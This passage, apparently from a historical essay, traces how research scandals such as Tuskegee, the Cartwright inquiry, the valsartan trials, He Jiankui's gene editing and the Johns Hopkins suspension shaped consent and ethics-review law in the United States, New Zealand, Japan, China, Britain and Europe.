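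The legal results came in 1974, when the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published its basic regulations on 30 May and the president signed the National Research Act on 12 July, according to the department's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978). The regulations therefore came before the statute often credited with them, although the department had agreed to issue them during Senate hearings that followed the exposure. Their content grew out of the 1966 grant policy, which the department had supplemented in 1971 with the Yellow Book, a booklet of more detailed guidance for the committees. The Tuskegee scandal led the department to turn that policy into formal regulations and Congress to back it.

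The official panel that investigated Tuskegee asked Congress to create a permanent body with authority to regulate at least all federally supported research on people. Congress instead created a temporary commission to give advice, an idea that had been before the Senate since 1968. The scandal led the government to adopt the measures that already had a draft and an official sponsor, but not the panel's new proposal.

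In early 1964, before the Tuskegee scandal, newspapers reported that federally funded researchers had injected patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn with cancer cells, a case Beecher later included in his article. The researchers claimed to have obtained consent, but many of the patients were incapacitated or spoke no English, and nobody had told the others that the cells were cancerous. Beecher's article also drew attention to a hepatitis study at the Willowbrook State School in New York, where researchers infected children with learning disabilities. Parents had signed a form, but it may have misled them, and taking part moved a child to the top of a long waiting list for admission.

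The National Academies link these cases to the grant policy of 1966, but neither led to a statute. Scandals may seem to produce laws or conditions on grants, depending on whether a historian starts with Tuskegee or Brooklyn.

### New Zealand's cervical cancer inquiry

New Zealand best supports the first account. In 1966 Herbert Green, a gynaecologist at National Women's Hospital in Auckland, began following women with abnormal cervical cells without giving them the standard treatment, because he doubted that the condition led to cancer. Within twenty years, many of the women had developed cervical cancer and some had died. Several of Green's colleagues published the figures in a medical journal in 1984, but the public took no notice.

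In June 1987 the journalists Sandra Coney and Phillida Bunkle told the story in *Metro*, an Auckland magazine. The government set up a judicial inquiry within ten days, according to the Women's Health Council's *The Cartwright Inquiry*. The judge, Silvia Cartwright, reported on 5 August 1988 and found the allegations largely correct. She recommended a legally binding code of patients' rights, an independent commissioner to handle complaints, and independent advocates for patients.

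The Health and Disability Commissioner's *Formation of HDC* describes what happened next. Helen Clark, then the health minister, introduced a bill in 1990. Her party lost power that year, but the bill survived, and in 1993 the new government's legislators extended it to disability services. It became law in October 1994. The code followed as a regulation in 1996 and gives everyone who uses a health or disability service ten rights, including the right to give informed consent. Independent ethics committees also began work throughout the country.

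As far as the record shows, no one had drafted this law before the magazine article, but not all of its ideas came from the judge. *Cartwright Inquiry, Pushback from Overseas* argues that feminists in the women's health movement drew on their own experience as patients to write the comprehensive plan on which the legislation was based. The argument is partisan, since its stated aim is to correct historians who had played down the feminists' part, but it is believable because women's health groups had been active for years and Coney and Bunkle came out of that movement. The plan was older than the inquiry's report.

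Section 10 of the *New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990* (1990) gives every person the right not to undergo medical or scientific experimentation without consent. Parliament passed the Act two years after Cartwright reported, but the section probably owes little to the scandal. It closely follows Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and one declared purpose of the Act is to affirm New Zealand's commitment to that treaty.

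### Valsartan in Japan

Valsartan is a blood-pressure drug that Novartis sold in Japan as Diovan. In the 2000s five Japanese medical schools ran trials of it with money and staff from the company, and *The Lancet* and the *European Heart Journal* published two of the main results. *Payments From Pharmaceutical Companies to Authors Involved in the Valsartan Scandal* reports that a Novartis statistician worked on the studies, that the papers did not disclose this, and that much of the data was fabricated. Journals eventually retracted the five main papers and three related ones.

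The affair exposed bad data. The victims were the doctors and patients who had relied on the results, and the volunteers whose participation had been wasted.

At the time, Japanese law covered trials that a company ran to get a drug approved. Academic trials of drugs already on sale came under government ethical guidelines, which were not legally enforceable, according to *Impact of the Clinical Trials Act on Noncommercial Clinical Research in Japan*. The valsartan studies came under the guidelines. When the affair became a national story in 2012 and 2013, the government first responded by strengthening them. *Medical Affairs in Pharmaceutical Companies and Related Pharmaceutical Regulations in Japan* dates the revision to December 2014 and says that it required monitoring and auditing of trials that academics had started.

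Parliament passed the Clinical Trials Act in April 2017, and it took effect a year later. Prosecutors had charged the former Novartis statistician under the only law that seemed to fit, a ban on false advertising of medicines. In March 2017 a Tokyo court acquitted him, ruling that articles in scientific journals were not advertisements. The acquittal exposed a gap in existing law, but it did not cause the Act, because the bill was already before parliament.

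In 2003, a group of Japanese lawyers and bioethicists published an outline of a law to protect research subjects, but the government did not take it up. The 2017 Act was narrower. According to *The Current Status and Future Direction of Clinical Research in Japan*, it covers research that intervenes in patients' treatment, while guidelines still govern observational studies. Adding a statute over part of the old guidelines looks a lot like layering, but parliament seems unlikely to have acted without the scandal.

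### Gene-edited babies in China

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists almost everywhere condemned the experiment. The risks of unintended changes to the girls' DNA were unknown, and doctors already had safe ways to keep a father's HIV from reaching his children. Chinese investigators found that He had forged the ethics approval.

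China's health ministry had prohibited the genetic manipulation of human embryos for reproductive purposes in its 2003 rules on assisted reproduction, but those rules carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court therefore convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, an offence lawmakers had intended for unlicensed doctors. It sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan.

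Legislators were already drafting a civil code, and in April 2019 a new draft included a provision on research involving human genes and embryos. The code took effect in January 2021. In December 2020 the legislature also amended the criminal law to make it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo. The amendment came into force on 1 March 2021, with a maximum sentence of three years in serious cases and seven in especially serious ones.

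Each account explains part of this. The prohibition dated from 2003, and the civil code would have passed anyway, but the specific crime is very hard to explain without He, since few legislatures would have considered it urgent in 2017. The new offence changed little for He himself, because the court had already imprisoned him without it. Its main effect was to make the penalty clear to later researchers.

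### Three British scandals

Hedgecoe also used British research scandals to test the prediction that scandals lead directly to change. In the first, Phillip Jones, a 21-year-old medical student in Cardiff, took part as a healthy volunteer in a trial of the sedative midazolam for the drug company Roche. Nine months later, in July 1984, he died of aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow to make blood cells. A volunteer in a Dublin trial had also died.

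The health secretary asked the Medicines Commission for advice, and the Commission asked the Royal College of Physicians. In 1986 the College recommended that independent scientists review the first trials of a drug in people. Ethics committees could not do this because most toxicology experts worked in industry or the civil service, so the College wanted the health department's medicines division to do it.

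A young man's death led to a report and modest improvements in guidance. The Commission accepted some of the College's other suggestions, such as compensation for injured volunteers, but said nothing about organised scientific review. It rejected statutory regulation of volunteer studies, preferring "a better system of self-regulation" by companies and researchers.

The second scandal was in Stoke-on-Trent, where doctors between 1989 and 1993 tested an incubator that used lower than normal air pressure to help newborn babies breathe. Parents later complained that nobody had told them their children were in an experiment. An official panel criticised the local ethics committee for not knowing the existing informal guidance, but accepted that few committees would have known it in the early 1990s. The panel's main recommendation was formal guidance on the management of research throughout the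 health service.

The department published such a framework in 2001. The standard account treats it as a consequence of the scandal, but the panel's members wrote, in a letter replying to their critics, that they had been "well aware" the department was already working on one. The Stoke case therefore does not clearly support the first account.

Pathologists at Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, kept organs from dead children without their parents' knowledge. An official inquiry reported in 2001 that the professor of pathology, Dick van Velzen, had collected most of the organs for research. Parliament responded with the Human Tissue Act 2004, which makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to store or use organs and tissue for research without proper consent.

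Hedgecoe does not count this against his argument, because he says the Act reached far beyond research and ethics committees merely take account of it, as they do of data-protection law. That is a fair account of what shaped the committees, but it is less convincing on whether scandals turn consent into binding law, because Alder Hey plainly did so for a large class of research. The older British statute, from 1961, had required doctors only to make reasonable enquiries about relatives' objections and set no penalty. As in China, the scandal led to a punishment for breaking a rule that already existed.

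One British reform had no scandal behind it. Even after the department's 1991 guidelines, a researcher running a study at many hospitals had to apply to a separate ethics committee at each. In 1997 the department created regional committees to review any study at more than four sites, and regional review gradually displaced local review. An interviewee told Hedgecoe that the change was largely because the minister saw drug research as "a good money-spinner for the UK". A group representing research participants sat on the body that planned the reform, but disliked the result enough to have its name removed from the report.

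### Hedgecoe's explanation

Scandals did change the regulation of ordinary medical practice in Britain, which complicates these findings. The sociologist Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues have argued that a run of cases involving bad doctors ended 150 years of professional self-regulation. Doctors had an implicit contract with the public and the state that let them govern themselves as long as they kept patients safe. If they failed, the state could withdraw this privilege.

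Hedgecoe argues that research has no such contract to lose. Doctors do research, but so do nurses, statisticians, pharmacologists and company employees, who share no register and no code of ethics. He calls ethics review "professional self-regulation without a profession". A research scandal discredits a hospital or a professor, but nobody can punish researchers as a group by withdrawing their right to regulate themselves. He adds that the health department, which took over from the College, also wanted research to flourish, so the system continued to serve researchers.

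The first half of this explanation is ingenious, but it doesn't fit the United States. American research in 1972 had no single profession either, and the Act of 1974 covered psychologists as well as doctors. A simpler explanation for Britain is that ministers always had a respectable body to hand the problem to. When Jones died, they could ask the College, and when the College proposed something expensive, the Medicines Commission could recommend better self-regulation. By then, the Patients' Association's 1977 bill had failed years earlier.

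His evidence is also strongest for the roughly twenty years from the late 1960s, for which he used government files that show what officials told each other at the time. For later events he relied more on published reports and on interviews with 21 people, of whom nine were policymakers, six were from industry and six were commentators. Former officials may well remember planning calmly when they were reacting to headlines. Still, he started from an institution and looked for the causes of its changes. Most writers start from a famous scandal and look for its effects, so they are almost certain to find some. He leaves open whether other countries follow the British pattern, which he says is a question for research.

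### Germany had rules before the camps

The earliest case comes from Prussia. In 1892 Albert Neisser, a professor in Breslau who had discovered the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea, was looking for a way to prevent syphilis. He injected girls and women, some of them prostitutes, with serum from syphilis patients without telling them what he was doing. Several later developed the disease. Neisser said they had caught it through prostitution.

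Newspapers took up the case at the end of the decade, the Prussian parliament debated it, and a disciplinary court fined him. On 29 December 1900 the minister responsible for medical affairs instructed the heads of clinics to forbid interventions on minors and people without legal capacity unless the purpose was diagnosis, healing or immunisation. Competent adults had to give clear consent to interventions without such a purpose after hearing about the possible harm.

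The Reich interior ministry's fuller guidelines of February 1931 also came after years of criticism in the press, much of it from Julius Moses, a doctor and Social Democratic member of parliament. People often link them to a disaster in Lübeck in 1930, when a contaminated tuberculosis vaccine killed more than seventy infants. But the Reich Health Council had discussed draft guidelines in March 1930, before the deaths became known. As in the Stoke-on-Trent case seventy years later, people credited a catastrophe for rules that were already being drafted.

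Neither text set a penalty for researchers who ignored it, and neither created an outside body to check compliance. The Prussian directive left responsibility with the head of the clinic, who was often the person who wanted to do the experiment. The Nazi government never formally repealed the 1931 guidelines, but they did not protect prisoners in the camps. A statute might not have protected them either, since the state had sponsored the experiments and would have had to prosecute its own doctors.

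### What a scandal needs

The amount of harm is a poor guide to whether a law will follow. The rules for volunteer trials stayed voluntary after Phillip Jones died, while Japan passed a statute in response to falsified data.

Publicity outside medicine comes closer to being a requirement for law. Doctors could already read about Tuskegee in medical journals, and Green's results were in print three years before they drew attention outside gynaecology. In both cases officials acted after journalists wrote for the general public. But newspapers also covered the Brooklyn cancer injections, so publicity isn't enough to produce law.

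A scandal was also much more likely to produce law if someone in office already had a text. Kefauver had a bill, the American health department had its grant policy, and the Chinese ministry had a ban without a penalty. Officials in New Zealand had no such text, and the law came only because a judge had written specific recommendations and two successive governments stuck with them. Gradual drafting therefore explains most of what the laws required, while scandals explain why legislators voted when they did.

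The last condition is that ministers have run out of alternatives to legislation. Promising better guidelines is easy and popular with doctors, and governments have usually tried it first, as Britain did after Jones and Japan did in 2014. The promise is hard to repeat once guidelines have visibly failed. The valsartan trials had taken place under guidelines, and He Jiankui had forged the approval that the Chinese rules relied on. The Public Health Service was itself still running the Tuskegee study six years after it began requiring its grant holders to submit their research to committees.

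Even when a scandal produces a law, the law's sponsors may not get everything they wanted. Kefauver had set out to lower drug prices, but thalidomide gave Congress a compelling reason only to make drugs safer. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* notes that the price controls in his original bill did not survive.

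## Officials and legislators who turned proposals into law

American legislators who wanted a rule on human experiments in the 1970s found one already written. James Shannon, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1955 to 1968, had more to do with that than anyone else. During his tenure, Congress raised the agency's budget past a billion dollars a year.

NIH wrote its first rules for its own research hospital, the Clinical Center, which opened in 1953. The hospital admitted patients and healthy volunteers. Most of the healthy volunteers belonged to religious sects and served as an obligation of their faith. Under a procedure of 17 November 1953, a staff committee reviewed every project that used healthy volunteers, and the NIH director had final authority. Researchers had to treat subjects as members of the research team, explain the study in terms they could follow, and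 get written consent if the study was unusually hazardous.

The rules for research on patients were looser, and the committee saw these projects only if somebody referred them. Frankel's 1972 study drew on NIH records and interviews with the officials involved. Shannon later told Frankel that this approach was deliberate, because NIH had thought it intrusive for an administrative body to come between doctor and patient.

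University researchers with NIH grants did not have to follow even these rules. Panels of scientists judged the merit of each application and an advisory council judged its relevance, but neither had to apply any ethical standard. In the late 1950s NIH considered adopting the Nuremberg Code, or something like it, for its grant holders, but gave up because officials couldn't devise one code to fit every kind of experiment.

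In 1960 the National Institutes of Health paid Boston University to find out what researchers were doing without a rule. In 1962, fifteen years after the Nuremberg Code, the university surveyed 86 departments of medicine, and 52 replied. Nine had a written procedure for clinical research, and only two of those procedures covered clinical research in general. Sixteen departments used special consent forms.

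### Shannon overrules his advisers

Shannon recalled being particularly disturbed when a university surgeon transplanted an animal's kidney into a patient without consulting anyone at the medical school. The transplant failed, and Shannon thought it had offered the patient no likely benefit and produced no new knowledge. He was also reviewing NIH's own research, institute by institute, and finding that doctors who tried non-standard procedures on sick people faced less scrutiny than they would have with healthy people.

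Discussions of a policy began in late 1963, and early the next year Shannon asked an NIH administrator, Robert Livingston, to study the question. Livingston's report of November 1964 found that clinical research had no generally accepted code, that its legal status was ambiguous, and that institutions differed widely in what they considered acceptable. Yet the report advised against a federal standard, on the grounds that it would probably "inhibit, delay, or distort" research, and favored having a body outside the government write any general guidelines. One participant remembered strong resistance in the group to NIH doing anything at all.

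Shannon called this part of the report "wholly unsatisfactory". He took his advisers to be saying that the agency should not concern itself with what the scientists it funded did inside their own institutions. He agreed that somebody should write a statement of principles, but a statement gave him nothing to enforce. If the advisers had decided the matter, the result would probably have been another voluntary code.

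He wanted outside support before acting, so he took the matter to the National Advisory Health Council, a panel of non-government doctors and scientists. He thought it would be better for restrictions to come from people who would have to live under them than from "federal bureaucrats". On 28 September 1965 he told the council that a doctor seeking new knowledge has stepped out of the normal relationship with a patient and may be unable to judge the experiment objectively, so colleagues should discuss it beforehand.

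The council decided against detailed rules. Council member Dael Wolfle explained that general rules would be too vague and specific ones would have to anticipate too many situations. On 3 December the council adopted a resolution that closely followed Shannon's thinking, and Surgeon General William Stewart made it a condition of Public Health Service grants on 8 February 1966.

Beecher's article appeared that June, four months after the policy it is often credited with prompting. Schrag (2009), in *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, dates the NIH study group to early 1964. Stewart revised the policy two weeks after the article for an administrative reason. Universities kept sending one promise for the whole institution when the policy asked for one per application, and an NIH official had already described the confusion in a memorandum of 18 April. If Beecher influenced the policy,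 he did so earlier. Frankel mentions that Beecher's 1959 book on human experimentation reminded the medical community of the problem.

### Why the officials acted

Some of them were worried about lawsuits. The Public Health Service had helped fund the Brooklyn cancer-cell injections. At the September meeting one participant warned that if the case came to court, the Service would "look pretty bad" for having no way of even knowing about such problems. A related case reached a New York court. The hospital demanded that the Service take over its defence, and the Service refused. The parties settled, reportedly for a large sum, so no judge ruled on whether a funder was liable. In October 1965 Edward Rourke, a government lawyer, advised the Surgeon General that the Service needed to define how far its responsibility went.

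Congress was another worry, since it supplied the money. Two weeks before the council met, Representative Cornelius Gallagher wrote to the Surgeon General about personality tests in federally funded research and asked for effective guidelines on privacy. Wolfle said the council wanted to protect subjects from occasional lapses and to assure Congress and the public that good practice was required.

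Shannon told the council that keeping the government out of trouble was a "minor" responsibility and that the major one was to help sound research flourish. Frankel largely accepts the officials' account of their motives. He lists five values behind the policy, starting with the belief that nobody may risk another person's health without that person's knowledge and consent. But he interviewed the officials five years later, several of them read his drafts, and few people would volunteer that they had acted from fear of a lawsuit. The 1965 transcript is better evidence, and it plainly shows a fear of embarrassment.

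Even so, liability can't be the whole explanation. The discussions began before newspapers reported the Brooklyn case. If NIH had worried only about its legal position, it could have asked universities to sign a statement accepting responsibility. The council advising its heart institute adopted such a statement for hazardous projects in March 1965, and in July an NIH committee endorsed the principle for the other institutes. Shannon went further and insisted that other people review an experiment before it began.

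The officials also thought close federal surveillance was improper as well as impractical, and they saw a grant as support for a scientist's own work, with as few conditions as possible. So they gave the review to the researcher's colleagues. Riley (2013), a law professor at the University of Virginia, points out that this choice let academic medicine keep considerable autonomy. The choice also helps explain why, as Shannon remembered it, there was little opposition.

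### From Mondale to Kennedy

The first human heart transplant, performed by the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard in December 1967, drew Congress's attention to the ethics of medical research. Early in 1968 Senator Walter Mondale of Minnesota proposed a national commission on the ethical, legal and social implications of such research. The Senate held seven days of hearings in March and April and published them as *National Commission on Health Science and Society* (1968).

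Barnard testified that Mondale's proposed commission would hold American surgeons back. Stewart described the 1966 policy as a compromise between federal intervention in every case and leaving the decision to a single scientist, which gave senators a reason to think the problem was already being handled. Mondale's resolution was also muddled, because it asked one commission to examine both the efficiency of health research and its ethics. Although his idea was serious, agencies risked nothing by ignoring it. The resolution failed, and so did another attempt in 1971.

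Within weeks of the Tuskegee study's exposure in July 1972, officials in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare were exchanging memoranda about turning their guidelines into formal regulations. Schrag found from the department's files in the National Archives that these officials thought the guidelines already protected subjects adequately, but wanted regulations because Congress might otherwise impose its own. One proposal, the *National Human Experimentation Standards Boards Act* (1972), appeared in the Congressional Record on 15 September. Charles McCarthy, who had recently joined the NIH staff, warned that unless the department produced something impressive, Congress might hand control of human experiments to a separate agency.

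Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, made the threat credible. *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) describes his hearings, which ran from February to July 1973. In his opening statement, Kennedy went well beyond research grants and asked whether the country could tolerate a system in which an individual physician alone judged whether an experimental procedure was safe. Beecher testified, as did the Yale psychiatrist Jay Katz, who warned that doctors were increasingly calling experiments "therapy" so that the guidelines would not apply.

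Senator Hubert Humphrey proposed a national board to review all planned medical experiments on people that used federal money. His proposal was close to what the official Tuskegee panel had recommended, and far more than the department wanted. Paul Rogers sponsored the legislation in the House. A subcommittee there held two days of hearings in September and published them as *Biomedical research ethics and the protection of human research subjects* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1974).

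On 9 October 1973 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published draft regulations that mostly restated the review requirement it had applied to all its grants since 1971. It received about 200 comments. Some commenters wanted the regulations to cover only physical risks, or to treat behavioural research differently, and department officials had similar doubts. The department issued the regulations on 30 May 1974. McCarthy later said that, under time pressure from Kennedy, it had skipped or rushed its usual internal checks and produced "a set of flawed regulations".

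On 27 June 1974 the Senate approved the final version of the National Research Act by 72 votes to 14, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 865*, and President Nixon signed it on 12 July. The first part of the Act paid for the training of young scientists, and the second protected research subjects. Senators could not vote against the review boards without also voting against money for research, which must have made the bill harder to oppose.

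### What each side gave up

Alexander Capron, a law professor who had testified at Kennedy's hearings, later described the bargain to a federal bioethics commission. According to the transcript, *Federal Oversight of Research Involving Human Subjects*, some members of Congress had wanted a statute with penalties for violating subjects' rights, and NIH had steadfastly opposed it. The department eventually dropped its objection to having any regulations, and in return the Senate dropped its plan to write the penalties into law. Institutions that received Public Health Service money now had a statutory duty to maintain review boards.

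Congress also gave up the separate agency and accepted the temporary and much weaker National Commission instead. PRIM&R's *In Memoriam*, an obituary of McCarthy by an association for people who work in research ethics, credits him with drafting the provisions that created the commission and described its mission. He had earlier warned his colleagues in the department about a rival agency.

The law also left out Kennedy's question about ordinary medical practice. Robert Cooke, one of the commissioners, thought that any mention of investigating practice would have caused such a fuss in Congress and organised medicine that the bill would never have left committee.

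John Fletcher, the first ethicist on the Clinical Center's staff, thought the bargain was a mistake. He told Capron's commission that having NIH "effectively regulating itself" was a conflict of missions that had demoralised the whole system. Capron recounts, for example, that NIH's own scientists repeatedly delayed cooperating with the office that enforced the rules, itself part of NIH, until the office threatened to disclose that they had not complied with federal policy.

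McCarthy, who had run that office, also wanted a stronger one, but inside the department. He argued that a small agency would not survive in Washington without a cabinet secretary to protect it. That seems fair, though it leaves the conflict of interest largely in place. If Kennedy had held out for an independent board, he could have come away with nothing, as Mondale had twice. Instead, he got binding regulations from officials who had thought their guidelines were sufficient, and it is hard to see who else would have made them act.

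### The National Commission and the Belmont Report

The commission first met in December 1974 and held its forty-third and last meeting in September 1978. Congress had authorised it for two years and extended it twice. The commission issued 17 reports, including recommendations on research with fetuses, prisoners, children and people in mental institutions. The Act required the secretary to publish the recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them, which made them hard to ignore.

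The secretary could act only on research that the department conducted, funded or regulated. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects (1978) explained that it therefore directed its recommendations on all other research to Congress. Capron reported that the department's 1981 regulations largely adopted the commission's proposals, except those on children, which the department took up later, and those on people in mental institutions.

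The Act also gave the commission a duty very close to what Mondale had proposed in 1968, a "special study" of the ethical, social and legal implications of advances in biomedical research. According to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (1979), the commission carried out the study with a panel of consultants and a national opinion survey.

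The Act also required the commission to identify the basic ethical principles of research on people. The commission did so in the Belmont Report, named after the Smithsonian conference centre where members had met in February 1976. The report sets out three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits, and justice requires them to choose subjects fairly, so that poor or captive people do not carry the risks for everyone else.

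The commission also had to separate research from medical practice, the problem Katz had raised with Kennedy. Robert Levine, a consultant, wrote in 1975 that the two could not be described as mutually exclusive categories, but within a year the commissioners had decided to do so. They defined practice as interventions designed solely to help an individual patient and reasonably expected to succeed, and research as activity designed to produce general knowledge. Many new treatments fit neither definition, because doctors use them to help a patient without good evidence that they work. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the staff, suspected that Congress had been wrong to assume that research was riskier than practice.

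Tom Beauchamp worked for the commission and drafted much of the Belmont Report, so his paper with Yashar Saghai is partly an insider's account. They found that commissioners favoured better oversight of medical practice but chose not to propose regulations, largely for political reasons. The report's clear distinction between research and medical practice was a compromise, and federal regulations still use it.

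The Belmont Report had no legal force and set no penalties. Most people in American research can now name its three principles, but an encyclopaedia article, *Research Policy*, calls this a relatively recent development. The commission's definitions had a more direct effect because officials copied them into regulations, but the commission had not thought them all through. It recommended that "human subject" cover anyone from whom a researcher obtained data through interaction, which would have required prior review for nearly every interview by an anthropologist or political scientist.

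Schrag found little sign that the commission had studied such work. The commission's survey covered 729 behavioural projects and found harmful effects in four. A sociologist on its staff admitted that the commission had not looked at educational research in any detail. By 1979 officials agreed that the proposal went too far, and the 1981 regulations exempted many surveys and interviews. Kennedy's deadlines had led to a binding rule in 1974, but seven years later the department was still deciding whom it should cover.

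### Who carried the European treaty

In Europe, the sponsors were mostly institutions. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union, had had an expert committee on bioethics since 1985. In February 1990 its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, agreed on a non-binding recommendation on medical research.

According to the convention's explanatory report, Secretary General Catherine Lalumière raised the subject at a conference of European justice ministers in Istanbul in June 1990. On her proposal, the ministers recommended that the expert committee examine the possibility of a framework convention, a treaty that states general principles and leaves the details to later protocols. It probably helped that justice ministers were used to making treaties and did not have hospitals' interests to protect.

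The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, backed the proposed treaty in June 1991, and three months later the Committee of Ministers instructed the experts to draft it. The draft they published in July 1994 met strong opposition, especially in Germany, where critics objected to research on people who could not consent. The Assembly gave its opinion on the draft in 1995 and on a revised version in 1996. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text in November 1996, with Germany abstaining, and governments began signing it in Oviedo the following April.

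This took almost seven years, during which Lalumière left office and the expert committee changed its name and its chair. An American bill lapses when a Congress ends, so Mondale had to start again each time. The European draft could remain pending because the committee kept its instructions and staff, and the governments that would have to approve the text already met in the same organisation. The World Medical Association was also a permanent organisation with a well-known text, but its members were doctors' associations, so it could adopt nothing stronger than a declaration.

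The Council of Europe could not make any government sign or ratify the convention, and Germany has done neither. The committee went on to complete the protocol on medical research that the ministers had also requested in 1991, but governments could not sign it until January 2005.

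## How funders and drug regulators made the codes compulsory

The Council of Europe had to persuade each government to accept its treaty, but the US Public Health Service could refuse to fund institutions that did not protect their research subjects. The Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) reports that few research institutions in the 1960s had any system for doing so, even though NIH had asked them to set one up. Surgeon General William Stewart's 1966 grant policy gave them a financial reason to comply.

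Drug regulators have similar power over companies, which cannot sell a new medicine without permission. Most of the legal force behind consent and ethics review comes from the threat of either losing funding or being refused approval.

### The grant condition, step by step

Under Stewart's revised order of 1 July 1966, a university or hospital first sent the Public Health Service its assurance, the standing promise that covered all its research on people. Stewart attached a model, but each institution had to add what expertise its review committee had, how it would monitor studies after they began, and how it would make sure that researchers followed the committee's advice. The Service's Division of Research Grants decided whether to accept the assurance.

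Before each study began, a committee of the investigator's colleagues assessed the subjects' rights and welfare, the consent methods, and the risks and benefits. No member could have a vested interest in the project, and the committee needed more than scientific skills. It did not have to include anyone from outside the institution.

The institution kept records of decisions and consent, and the order did not require it to submit them. A grant application included one sentence certifying that the committee had approved the work or would do so. In January 1967 the Service dropped that sentence, because its staff already checked for an approved assurance when they processed an application.

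That check enforced the order, because an institution without an approved assurance could not apply for a grant for research on people, even to renew or continue an existing one. A university that ignored the order risked the projects it was already running. The Service's staff and advisers could still recommend rejecting a study they thought too dangerous.

Stewart's office defended this design in December 1966, when grant holders asked how the order applied to psychology and social science. It said that surgery, drugs and strenuous exercise needed continuing oversight and full records, while a questionnaire mostly raised questions of privacy and free participation. No single set of rules would suit both, so people who understood each project had to consider it individually. In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians later took much the same view. Its *Guidelines on the Practice of Ethics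 Committees in Medical Research* (1984) described the Declaration of Helsinki and similar codes as general statements that gave little guidance on a particular proposal.

This is a good argument for having committees, but a weaker one for letting each institution choose its own committee and keep the records itself.

### From grant policy to the Common Rule

In 1966 the condition was only grant policy, which officials could change by memorandum. The 1974 regulations and the National Research Act gave it a firmer legal form. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had replaced the old health department, published a thorough revision of the regulations on 26 January 1981.

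Other parts of the government also paid for research on people. On 18 June 1991, 15 departments and agencies adopted the same text, according to HHS's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1991). Each agency put this text, now called the Common Rule, in its own regulations and could withhold its own money. A few, including the Central Intelligence Agency, follow the rule without having adopted it by regulation, according to Health Information & the Law. AmeriCorps, which runs national service programmes, adopted it as recently as October 2024.

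The Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule* describes the rule's text as virtually unchanged from 1991 until the 2017 revision, although research on stored tissue and data had changed a great deal by then. HHS had first proposed an overhaul in 2011. The final version added exemptions for low-risk research and required consent forms to open with a short summary of the key facts.

Universities and industry groups then wanted more time, and the government postponed the start by six months, Kwon reported in *New Federal Policy for Human Research Subjects Delayed*. Researchers eventually had until 21 January 2019 to comply, according to Berkeley Lab's *Compliance Date for Revised Common Rule Policy Is Jan. 21* (2019). Changing the rule's requirements was evidently harder than extending the rule to more agencies.

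The assurance requirement has remained through every revision and was still in force in June 2026, in the section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Assuring compliance with this policy*.

### Johns Hopkins loses its assurance

In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, volunteered for an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. She inhaled hexamethonium, a chemical the researchers were using to study how airways relax, and died of lung damage. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which had taken over enforcement from an office inside NIH the year before, sent five staff members and three outside experts to Hopkins on 16 July. They reviewed the files of more than 60 studies, and on 19 July OHRP suspended the university's assurance.

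OHRP (2001) found that the committee had approved the study without obtaining published reports linking the chemical to lung damage, which a routine database search would have found. The supplier had labeled the product for laboratory use only. The consent form called it a "medication" and did not mention that the FDA had never approved it for inhalation. The first volunteer had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days, and the researchers continued with the next two people without promptly reporting these symptoms.

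The problems went well beyond one study. The Hopkins committees did not discuss most new proposals at a meeting, and the medical school still had no minutes for 18 of the last 21 meetings. OHRP thought the staff were sincere and hard-working, but it also thought the school had too few committees and too little support for the amount of research they had to review.

The suspension stopped about 2,400 studies involving 15,000 people, according to PBS's *Research Halt*. California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research* reported that the university had received $419 million from the NIH the previous year, including $277 million for research on people. Hopkins called the order "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous", and the dean, Edward Miller, complained to reporters of "draconian measures", according to News On 6's *JOHNS HOPKINS' studies involving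 human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death*.

Miller's complaint is partly fair, because the order penalised hundreds of researchers who had nothing to do with Roche's death. But the same committees had approved their studies, often without discussion, and the order allowed people already enrolled to continue where that was in their interest. OHRP had also tried a gentler approach nine months earlier, when it wrote to Hopkins that continuing review had to be "substantive and meaningful". The inspectors found that Hopkins's reviews did not meet that standard.

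Hopkins submitted a plan to correct the faults on 21 July. PBS NewsHour's *Johns Hopkins to Resume Research* (2001) reported that OHRP approved it two days later and let research resume. The threat to Hopkins's funding achieved in four days, at least on paper, what a letter had not achieved in nine months. OHRP had accepted a promise to hold proper reviews, and nobody could yet know how good those reviews would be.

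### Consent as the price of testing a drug

American law bars companies from shipping an unapproved drug between states, except for testing under certain conditions. In 1962 Congress let the health department set these conditions, including animal tests, records and a signed agreement from each investigator. Congress also made consent a condition, subject to the exceptions that left much to the doctor's judgment.

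The law required proof that a drug works, and that proof had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including trials in people. This made the exemption far more important, because a drug maker could not get approval without trials or lawfully run them without the exemption. The FDA can also halt trials already running by imposing a "clinical hold", its counterpart to suspending an assurance.

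Patients can agree to join a trial knowing that neither they nor their doctors will learn who got the drug until the end, and millions have done so since 1962. Time was wrong when it argued that year, in defense of the exceptions, that a duty to tell patients about an experimental drug would make blind comparisons with a placebo impossible.

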